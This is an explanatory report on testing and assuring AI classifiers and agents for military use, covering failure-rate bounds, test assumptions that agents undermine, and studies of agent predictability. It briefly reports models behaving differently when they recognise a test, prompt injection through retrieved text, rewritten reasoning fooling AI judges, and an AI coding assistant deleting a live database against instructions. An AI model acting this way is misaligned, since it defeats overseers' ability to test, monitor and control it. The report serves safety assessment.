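Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically. They suggest that engineers design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so dependable. Under UK nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 times, which encouraged the use of separate protection systems. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible. An army could similarly require confirmation from radar,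 which fog barely affects, before anyone acts on the classifier's label.

Aviation guidance instead relied on good development practice and set no numerical requirements for software errors, because the available methods didn't give enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some engineers cite their earlier argument to defend this approach. They reply that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable system and that the industry has collected little evidence of how well such practice works. They seem right that the risk remains even if no one measures it. But critics of numerical requirements also have a point, since a precise number based on doubtful assumptions can make people more confident than they should be.

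By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was whether the simulation and the method of judging results were correct. For example, a test in which a computer labels a billion artificial pictures is of little use if the fog in them is unlike real fog. Littlewood and Strigini also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, because the limit depends on the system, the money available and what people already know about similar systems.

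Another option is to gather evidence in use while limiting the harm from a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars. A company starts with a small deployment, and each period of safe driving supports slightly more confidence about the next. The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend and then assume the worst case consistent with them. This method can still mislead, because the worst case depends on which quantity the assessors are estimating. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that assumptions that are pessimistic about the average failure rate can be optimistic about the chance that the rate is below a given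 limit.

### Why AI agents break the arithmetic

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as databases. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

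In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and examined the assumptions behind each one about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

Two of the five imagined scenarios illustrate most of the problems. In the maritime scenario, an agent combines radar, aircraft, submarine and allied reports into a picture of the sea around a naval task group, decides which sources to query, and maintains the picture from one watch to the next. In the force allocation scenario, an agent tracks units across a theatre of war and recommends where to send them.

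**Specifiability.** Testers assume that they can describe the system well enough in advance to choose representative tests.

1. *They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each.* The force allocation agent might move a maintenance unit between support areas. It might also move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could class both as "reassign a unit", try the first, and learn nothing about the second.
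2. *They know what the inputs will be.* The maritime agent chooses its own. If testers degrade one radar, the agent may turn to other sources, and it becomes harder to say what caused any change in the picture. Text that an agent retrieves can also contain hidden instructions from an enemy.
3. *They know what the system will connect to.* As new units come under command, the force allocation agent adds them to its calculations, perhaps with reporting systems that nobody included in the tests.

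**Stability.** They also assume that the system stays the same from one trial to the next and after the test.

4. *Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process.* An agent's early choices affect its later ones, and memories can carry over between runs. In the extreme case, 3,000 runs fall into ten batches of 300, and every run in a batch succeeds or fails together. The testers then have ten independent trials, and ten successes leave an upper bound of 26 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.
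5. *Evidence stays current until someone declares a change.* The maritime agent passes on its own inferences as well as the observations behind them, without marking which is which. What it has accumulated may change its behaviour although the software version is the same.
6. *The objective stays fixed.* Agents break goals into smaller ones and revise them. If the force allocation agent changes its priorities, it may be responding to new intelligence or may have misread the commander's intent. The recommendation can look the same in both cases.

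**Composability.** Testers assume that tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole.

7. *A component behaves much the same once it is part of a larger system.* Agents that work together pass each other messages written on the spot, so an agent may receive inputs unlike any in its own tests. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of an attacker's requests. By combining them, the attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time.

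**Supervisability.** Finally, they assume that a person can step in.

8. *The operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it.* The force allocation agent makes most recommendations when events move fastest, which is when officers have least time for each one. If officers approve nearly everything, the agent may be very good or they may have stopped checking. The approval rate alone can't distinguish the two.

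The fourth assumption matters most for the zero-failure bound, and published results often lack the details needed to check it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. Neither number can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. A reported rate of "0 per cent" can't support any bound unless the number of trials is also given.

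A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, as Needham and colleagues warned in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025).

### How the argument fails when the evidence is good

Richard and colleagues think that agents mainly damage one of the three parts of an assurance case, the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the navy claims that the maritime agent loses track of a ship on fewer than 1 watch in 1,000. Testers simulate 2,995 independent watches, each starting with an empty memory, and the agent never loses a ship. The claim is clear and the evidence is accurate. To connect them, the navy has to argue that the agent at sea is the same as the agent in the tests in every way that matters.

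A bound on an agent's failure rate applies only if the agent behaves in use as it did in testing. That may not hold for a naval agent tested with an empty memory, because after three weeks at sea its memory is full of old observations and guesses. The navy could wipe the memory every watch, but then the agent couldn't hand over its picture of the situation to the next watch, which is the purpose of having it. The problem wouldn't show up in the paperwork, because the software is unchanged and the tests are complete. More trials with an empty memory would tighten the bound without making it any more relevant to the agent at sea.

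Richard and colleagues inferred all this from public documents and the known properties of agents. They ran no tests, so they show how a test result could fail to carry over but not how often it does. Classified programmes may already deal with some of the gaps, and formal documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. The eight assumptions therefore work best as a list of questions to ask about a test report.

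### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues think the public record doesn't support broad claims such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They consider four narrower kinds of claim recoverable, provided that the methods behind them mature:

- **The agent has a bounded mission.** The navy might approve the maritime agent only to advise, in one sea area and with a fixed list of sources. Makers of self-driving cars define operating conditions in a similar way, but roads and weather are easier to list than what an enemy might do.
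- **Testers can recognise a bad plan when the outcome looks fine.** They examine the steps as well as the answer, so that an agent which reached the right position by querying a forbidden source would fail. Steps take a long time to check, and AI judges can be fooled. Richard and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, with its actions unchanged, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.
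- **Certain actions can't happen without a check.** A separate program could block any order to move a screening unit unless an officer has authorised it. This suits rules that people can state exactly, but not "carry out the commander's intent".
- **The agent varies from run to run within known limits.** Testers run the same task many times from the same starting memory and measure the spread. Later changes in behaviour then stand out from ordinary variation. A good average can still hide tasks on which the agent is very erratic.

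The blocking rule may be the most useful because it doesn't depend on predicting the agent. The officer has to authorise the move even if nobody foresaw that the agent would propose it. The checking program is simple enough to test or even prove correct, but it protects only against dangers its rules cover.

None of these four claims covers how agents behave in combination. To assess that, Richard and colleagues suggest, among other methods, testing attacks on the combined system as well as on each agent alone, but they call this practice immature. They did not assess whether current methods can support claims about human supervision, which they call the largest gap.

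### When test evidence expires

Ordinary software updates are a problem even without agents, because the bound from an old version doesn't automatically apply to a new one. If each trial takes ten minutes and testers run them one after another, 2,995 trials take about three weeks. If the developer updates the model every month, the army would have about one week to use each version with a 1 in 1,000 bound.

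Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no upper limit to the harm the new fault could do. They see no way to become confident in a fix except by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

Testers can save some effort on a new version if they can justify relying on evidence from the old one. The research on self-driving cars includes methods that do this by assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption needs its own support, because a new version of the classifier might be better on average but worse in fog.

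Smaller tests can at least detect large changes. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a way to retest agents after a change, with three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent has to succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. After 50 trials, the lower limit on its success rate is 78.9 per cent, so the verdict is inconclusive. With only two verdicts, testers might have passed the agent without enough evidence that it met the 85 per cent requirement.

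For an agent whose memory changes between updates, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed the tests. Testers would periodically give the frozen copy and the agent in use the same live inputs and compare the results. If the results differ, the agent has changed, though not necessarily for the worse. Nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a new round of tests.

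Most readiness frameworks, such as Browne and Bailey's, add criteria more than methods. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a US defence proposal, does add a procedure for keeping confidence justified after a system enters use. It would require each programme to write an assurance plan for the system's whole life, with three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. A system would count as assured only while the programme maintains that assurance, which includes retesting the system at intervals or after particular events.

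Richard and colleagues similarly want test evidence to come with expiry conditions and someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The maritime agent's approval might lapse after 30 days, when the navy adds a new source, or when the agent and its frozen copy disagree on more than a set share of ships. The commander would then need new evidence before relying on the agent again.

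## In what senses can a failure be predictable?

The calculations above bound a system's failure rate, but people may also want to predict other things about its failures. If the vehicle classifier keeps labelling 98 per cent of pictures correctly, its testers can expect about 20 errors in the next 1,000. But they may have no idea which pictures it will get wrong, what the wrong labels will be or how much harm the errors will cause.

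*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a system as predictable when people can anticipate indicators such as its performance and safety. Someone can anticipate one of these but not another, so calling a failure "predictable" means little unless we say who can foresee what about it, and how early.

### Five things that people can foresee

In the simplest sense, failure is predictable if we know how often a system fails overall. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, a paper on certifying US Navy weapons, note that machine-learning programs often identify objects correctly about 90 per cent of the time. That is good enough for a program that recommends work shoes, but not for one that has to tell a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. In both cases the rate helps someone decide whether to use the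 program, but it is much less help in judging whether the program has identified a particular tower correctly.

People may also know the conditions in which a system fails. The line between those conditions and the ones in which it succeeds is its error boundary. For the classifier, the boundary might be the edge of a fog bank. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a civilian example, an AI agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". A company that knew this boundary could give customers a button with the wording that works.

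Sometimes people can foresee a particular failure without knowing the general conditions under which the system fails. The classifier might give one picture a low confidence score, so the officer looks at it more carefully. A program that reads medical scans could pass the ones it scores lowest to a radiologist. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" mainly in this sense, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success on a task.

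A failure is predictable in form when people can foresee what will go wrong. In one of Nagy and Miller's examples, a weapon uses radar to find a turning point on its route, but somebody has recorded the point's elevation as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres. The weapon will probably fly into the ground, which is some 3,400 feet higher than recorded. An engineer who knows that people confuse feet and metres can foresee this form of failure and add a check for it without knowing which turning point has the wrong unit. Rabanser and colleagues mention a civilian case, in which a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. A city that expects this can have a lawyer review the answers, but that would not help if the chatbot usually failed by crashing.

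Nagy and Miller count at least 465 combinations of root cause (such as mislabelled data) and weapon function (such as navigation) that Navy safety assessors would have to consider. Assessors can use such a list to prepare for many forms of failure, but not to predict how often each will occur.

Finally, people may be able to limit how severe a failure can be even if they can foresee nothing else about it. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, discusses the Goalkeeper and Phalanx, air defence systems that fire at incoming projectiles. Because they stay in one position, the user knows roughly where their fire will go. This limits the area at risk, though a friendly aircraft could still be in it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a civilian case in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant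 had had access only to a copy, it could not have destroyed the original.

An average can hide the worst case here too. Rabanser and colleagues weight a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, then average over the tasks with violations. If an agent commits 99 low-severity violations and one high-severity violation, each in a separate task, the average is 0.2575, barely above the 0.25 it would be without the high-severity one. But they keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't make up for rare disasters.

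### Predictable by whom, and how early?

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines the widely held view that military AI should do what we expect (predictability) and do it for intelligible reasons (understandability). *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of the institute's work, adds that both qualities can change and that people can't measure them in the same way everywhere. They depend on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system. If a new officer takes over the classifier from an experienced one, its failures may become less predictable, even though the software and the weather are the same.

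For the classifier, the answers might look like this:

| What people foresee | Who is best placed to foresee it | How early | What an enemy could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate | Testers with representative pictures | Before deployment | Little, by itself |
| Conditions | Testers who sort errors by weather and terrain, or officers with long experience | Before deployment, or before each action | Create the bad conditions, for example with smoke |
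| Instance | The officer, if the confidence score is informative | Before acting on that picture | Build decoys that get a high score |
| Form | Developers and safety engineers who know the likely causes | Before deployment, in time to add a check | Disguise launchers as whatever the classifier confuses them with |
| Worst severity | Commanders, who decide what may follow from a label | Before deployment | Provoke the worst error, such as an attack on civilians |

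The knowledge needed to predict a failure may be split among several people. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines a lieutenant in Sana'a who orders an autonomous weapon to destroy any sniper nests it detects. The weapon fires at a house and kills ten civilians, because it had learned in an earlier conflict in the Caucasus that snipers often used houses with similar features. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that the house was an unlikely sniper's nest, since glare from a glass building obscured the view at the hours when patrols passed. But unless they also knew what the weapon had learned in the Caucasus, they had no reason to expect this mistake.

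Scherer notes that a soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other. A soldier using a weapon that keeps learning needs both "type training", in how the model works and learns, and "unit familiarity", knowledge of what that particular weapon has learned in earlier operations. Unit familiarity matters less for a classifier that stays the same between updates, because every copy makes the same errors. It matters a lot for something like the maritime agent, whose memory can make two copies of the same software behave differently.

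Who is responsible for a failure can also depend on which aspect of it was foreseeable. Scherer writes that under the law of armed conflict, commanders are responsible for a violation only if they had information that this type of violation was likely, or at least a significant risk, so knowing an overall error rate might not be enough. Spazian and colleagues describe a related paradox of "known unknowns". It may be impossible to hold people responsible for harm from a fault that nobody could specifically anticipate. Yet all autonomous systems fail, so people can know that the rate of harm isn't zero without being able to foresee the instance or the form. They may still be able to limit the severity, for example by keeping the weapon away from towns, and it seems fair to hold them responsible for that.

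In a 2021 UNIDIR press release, Holland Michel goes further and calls autonomous systems unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" seems too strong. Spazian and colleagues list the most common data problems, including incomplete data, false data and differences between development data and the data encountered in use, so engineers can prepare for at least some forms of failure. Autonomous systems are probably not unique in this respect either. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) cites nuclear plants and space shuttles as evidence that complex systems fail in ways their designers and operators did not anticipate.

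The earlier people can predict a failure, the more options they have for dealing with it. Before deployment, an army can redesign, restrict or reject a system. Before an action, an operator can check or ignore a recommendation. Once a weapon is on its way, the operator can only try to stop it, which requires a working link. The 2016 paper notes that a commander might give up the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down in order to keep radio silence and surprise the enemy. A warning after launch would then be useless because the operator couldn't act on it.

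Some failures also arise too late for testers to foresee. Nagy and Miller imagine a ship's crew loading new training data into a weapon over a poor connection. Interruptions damage the file, but the crew thinks the download worked. Nobody then knows how likely the weapon is to malfunction or what it would do if it did.

### Determinism, consistency and explanation

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. *Predictability*, an essay on real-time computing, warns that people in that field often treat "predictable" and "deterministic" as synonyms. The essay places determinism at the top of a scale of predictability, but a deterministic program is fully predictable only to someone who can work out its output in advance. A deterministic classifier will always give the same picture the same label, but an officer using it still won't know how it will label a new picture.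 Running the classifier on the new picture will show the label, but not whether it is correct.

Conversely, a random process can have a well-known failure rate. Suppose a program rolls a fair 20-sided die for each picture and mislabels the picture whenever it rolls a 1. Nobody can foresee which pictures it will mislabel, but anyone who knows about the die can foresee that it will mislabel about 5 per cent of them. Chance makes individual failures harder to foresee, but not necessarily their rate. This qualifies the 2016 UNIDIR paper's claim that machine-learning systems are stochastic, meaning that chance affects them, "and so predictability is a challenge". Many trained classifiers also involve no chance once they are in use.

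Consistency is closer to predictability but still different. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and they average this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. Agent A always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. Agent B has an even chance on every task, so its score approaches 0 over many runs. Users can find out which of their regular tasks agent A can do by trying each one once. Agent A's consistency doesn't help them predict whether it will succeed on a new task unless its failures follow some pattern.

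An explanation tells people why a system did something, but it may come only after the system has failed. Article 36, a group that works on weapons policy, argues in a podcast that users need to understand a system sufficiently because otherwise they will lose the ability to predict what it does. This claim is more plausible for unfamiliar conditions than for familiar ones, where experience alone may be enough to foresee a failure.

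### Calibration and discrimination

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and an operator could use the scores to foresee particular failures. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. They discriminate well if correct answers tend to have higher scores than incorrect ones.

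Suppose two systems each label 1,000 pictures:

| | Confidence | Pictures | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System one | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| System two | 99% | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| | 9% | 100 | 9 | 91 |

Both systems are 90 per cent accurate and perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues check calibration by sorting answers into groups by confidence, measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. For both systems, every gap is zero. Yet system one gives every picture the same confidence score, so the score can't help an officer separate correct labels from incorrect ones.

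To measure discrimination, pair every success with every failure and count how often the success has the higher score. For system two there are 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs. The success has the higher score in 891 × 91 = 81,081 of them, and the scores are equal in another 8,838. With ties counted as half, the result is (81,081 + 4,419) / 90,000, or 95 per cent. System one gets 50 per cent, the same as guessing, because every pair is a tie. (The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so it would give 90 per cent and zero.)

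An officer with time to check 100 labels could find 91 of system two's 100 errors by checking its 100 low-confidence labels. With system one, the officer would have to pick labels at random and would find about 10 errors. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination. A lower score is better, and system one scores 0.09 while system two scores about 0.017.

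A score can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If a system gave 60 per cent confidence to every correct label and 50 per cent to every wrong one, the scores would be misleading as probabilities, but an officer who knew the pattern could catch every error.

Both measures depend on the mix of test pictures. Suppose system two's nine high-confidence errors were on the only foggy pictures in the test. In a foggy delta, it might then mislabel every picture with 99 per cent confidence.

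### Error boundaries that people can learn

Even if the confidence score doesn't help, an operator may be able to learn where the system fails. This is easiest when the failures depend on few conditions. The rule "ignore it in fog" has only one. If errors depend on a combination of ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and an operator who sees 20 errors in 1,000 pictures has far too few examples to work out the pattern.

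The boundary also has to be stable. If each monthly update moves it, what the officer learned in March may be wrong in April. The boundary doesn't have to be perfectly sharp, though. An officer who ignores the classifier in fog will usually do better than one who trusts it, even if it gets one foggy picture in five right.

The operator also has to be able to tell, before acting, which side of the boundary a case is on. An officer can see fog in the picture, but if the classifier fails whenever a camera uses a certain compression setting, the officer can't tell unless the display shows the setting. That boundary is just as simple as the one for fog and may be just as stable. Even a clear display helps only if operators believe it. According to the 2016 UNIDIR paper, operators in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit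 their idea of how the plant could work.

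## Do current AI systems fail in predictable ways?

AI agents are much better at estimating how often they will succeed than they were in early 2024. They have also improved at recognizing their own wrong answers in a simulated customer-service job, but not in open-ended research tasks. Many still complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and testers still find kinds of failure they had not anticipated. The evidence comes from civilian tests of language models and agents built on them, so it applies to military systems only by analogy.

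### How researchers tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues built agents on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the agents on two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with known right answers.

The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files or running code. A question might be "What is the latest census population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" People typically get more than 90 per cent of the questions right. In the second, τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state.

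Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Wrong keys are especially harmful to a study of predictability, because they make an agent that is rightly confident in a correct answer look overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved measured calibration for most agents.

The plan was to run each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the instructions were reworded, tools failed at random, or the data format changed. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. An airline can use this rating to decide which refunds to check, but it comes too late to stop a refund the agent has already issued.

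The study used only one agent program for each benchmark, and a different program might make the same model more or less predictable. The study also stops at May 2026, and its online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 as not yet tested.

### Does the same task give the same result?

Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund and the agent approves it in three of five attempts. The (2p − 1)² formula gives the agent an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 on that task. If it approved the refund in four of five attempts, it would score 0.36.

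(The first version of the paper had a mistake in this formula, which gave zero to every task on which the five results were not all the same. Scores from that version are therefore lower than the corrected ones, and nobody should compare the two.)

The table below gives scores for three of the 15 models. The GAIA scores come from Princeton University's *Benchmark*, and the τ-bench scores come from three other pages of the dashboard, *Agent*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The approximate values are differences between published averages. A score of 1 is perfect for both calibration and discrimination, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

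| Model | Benchmark | Tasks completed | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
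| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | about 0.8 | about 0.9 | about 0.7 |

GPT-5.5 completed nearly twice as many GAIA tasks as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. Its average consistency score was 0.60. Tasks that it completed on some attempts and failed on others score at least 0.04, so at least two-fifths of the tasks must have had such mixed results. Someone who tried GPT-5.5 once on each of those tasks would have learned little about whether it would succeed the next time.

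Claude 3 Haiku has the best consistency score of the three on GAIA because it nearly always failed. An agent that fails every task every time gets a consistency score of 1. Such an agent's failures are perfectly predictable, but knowing this only helps people decide not to use it.

The score is also too high for erratic agents when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because its results on a task will sometimes split four to one or all be the same by chance. If the runs are independent, a score of 0.60 over five runs corresponds to about 0.50 over a very large number of runs.

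Where the models allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues set them to always pick the most probable next word, which removes the deliberate randomness in their output. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. Many people use models with the randomness switched on, so they may well see less consistent results than Rabanser and colleagues did.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. Agents also tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the computing power they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. An inspector who has approved the steps of one run therefore can't assume that the next will follow the same steps, even if both succeed.

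### How much more reliable have agents become?

The study's best-known claim is that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which capability improved rapidly. In Princeton University's published averages across both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku completed 16.7 per cent of tasks and scored 0.69 for overall reliability. The agent with the highest reliability score completed 74.6 per cent and scored 0.87. Accuracy therefore rose by about 58 points out of 100, and reliability by only 18.

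This comparison exaggerates the difference, because reliability started much closer to its maximum. The better agent closed about 70 per cent of the gap between Haiku's accuracy and a perfect score, and about 58 per cent of the same gap for reliability. Measured this way, reliability still improved more slowly than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller.

The reliability score also depends partly on accuracy. It is the average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and the predictability score is one minus the Brier score. An agent that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its true success rate, scores 0.75 for predictability at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.84 at 80 per cent, though in both cases its confidence is useless for finding errors. Part of the measured gain in reliability may therefore just be a gain in accuracy. The separate scores for consistency,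 calibration and discrimination are more informative than the total.

Unless they are always right, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, so accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable an agent is. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but no agent in the study was close to that.

### Can agents tell which of their answers are wrong?

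Calibration improved a great deal. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 62 percentage points on average (a score of 0.38), while the difference for GPT-5.5 was 12 points. Most agents were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. A user who has seen enough results can adjust for either error.

Discrimination, which a user needs to pick out the wrong answers, generally improved on τ-bench but showed no clear improvement on GAIA. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, worse than guessing, because it tended to be more confident when it had failed, while GPT-5.5 scored about 0.7. On GAIA, some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agent with the highest accuracy in Princeton University's GAIA results, 79.2 per cent, had the lowest discrimination of all 15 agents, at 0.57, which is not much better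 than guessing.

A user who sees that an agent's average confidence roughly matches its accuracy might reasonably start to trust its confidence in particular answers. This could be dangerous, because on GAIA that trust would often be misplaced.

Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench is easier to judge because the agent has a limited set of actions and the customer's reactions give it clues. On GAIA, the agent may find a wrong figure on a web page and see no sign of the error. Many military intelligence tasks are probably more like GAIA in this respect, because the enemy doesn't correct the analyst's mistakes.

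The improvement in discrimination on τ-bench is less certain than the improvement in calibration. All the percentages on the dashboard pages for these three models are fractions of 78, which fits three runs of the 26 tasks but not five. On that count, GPT-5.5 failed only about 16 times, so chance could explain a good part of its lead over GPT-5.2 in discrimination. The paper is also inconsistent. Its text says discrimination on τ-bench has generally improved, but a chart caption says most models' confidence scores there carry no information about correctness.

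All these scores depend on asking the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues left out other methods, such as training a separate program to spot failing runs or examining the model's internal calculations, because most users of commercial models can't apply them or would find them too expensive. An army with access to a model's internals might be able to predict its failures better than these results suggest.

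### Rewording, faults and changed formats

For the vehicle classifier, the important condition was fog. Many more conditions might matter for agents, and the study covered three kinds of change.

In the first, another model reworded each instruction five times as a hurried person might type it, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. On GAIA, agents kept between 66 and 100 per cent of their accuracy. GPT-5.5 kept 91 per cent, so its accuracy fell from 62.8 to about 57 per cent. On τ-bench, most of the newest models lost little, perhaps because a misread request there can lead to only a few possible actions, whereas on GAIA it can send the agent on a completely different search.

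In the second test, tools failed at random, for example by timing out or returning an error. Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95 per cent of their GAIA accuracy, but the test was mild. Each tool call had a 20 per cent chance of a fault, and the testing program then retried the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery. The chance that all three retries failed was 10.5 per cent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent had to deal with a lasting fault on only about 2 per cent of its calls.

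The third kind of change affected formats, such as the names of data fields or the way dates were written. Most agents handled these well too. Rabanser and colleagues point out that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

An AI system can get a good robustness score even if the tasks it fails change. If an agent completes 100 tasks, and rewording the instructions makes it fail 20 of those but complete 20 others that it had failed before, its accuracy stays the same and it gets a perfect robustness score. But a user who had learned which tasks it could do would now be wrong about 40 tasks.

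The study also left out deliberate attacks. Its results cover accidents and ordinary variation, so they are no basis for predicting how an agent will fail when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Do failures match what people expect?

An operator can also predict failures without help from the system, by generalising from what they have seen it get right and wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again about the first question. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

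For most pairs of questions chosen at random, the first answer didn't change anyone's mind about the second. When people did generalise, they did so in fairly regular ways, and a small language model could learn to predict when they would. The model predicted that people would change their minds 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 32 per cent after a right one.

People's expectations about which questions a model would answer correctly were often wrong. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly identified which position a footballer was playing after several players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question, but it got that one wrong.

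Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show why this matters. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. B is at least as good as A on every question. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three kinds. A user tries both models and correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic. The user also sees B solve some multivariable calculus and wrongly concludes that B can answer all three kinds.

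The user therefore gives A 100 questions, and it gets them all right. B gets 300 questions and answers 200 correctly. B is the better choice if a wrong answer does little harm, because it solves twice as many problems, but A is better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. A user who knew about B's gap would be better off with B in either case, so B is the worse choice only when the user is mistaken about where it fails.

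Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's performance, giving more and more weight to misplaced confidence. When confidence in a wrong answer and doubt about a right one counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When confidence in a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse in use when mistakes have serious consequences.

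The measured effect is tiny, though. At a weight of 99, the score is close to people's average doubt about answers that turned out to be wrong. So people gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62 per cent chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61 per cent. The small language model estimated these beliefs on a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and a difference of one point could be chance. The score adjusts for how many answers each model got wrong, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm in total than Alpaca, which made many more mistakes.

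A more solid finding is that people were too optimistic about the wrong answers of all eight models, to almost the same degree. The models are from 2023 or earlier, and people have since had years to learn what language models are bad at. The calculus example applies to any model with gaps its users don't expect.

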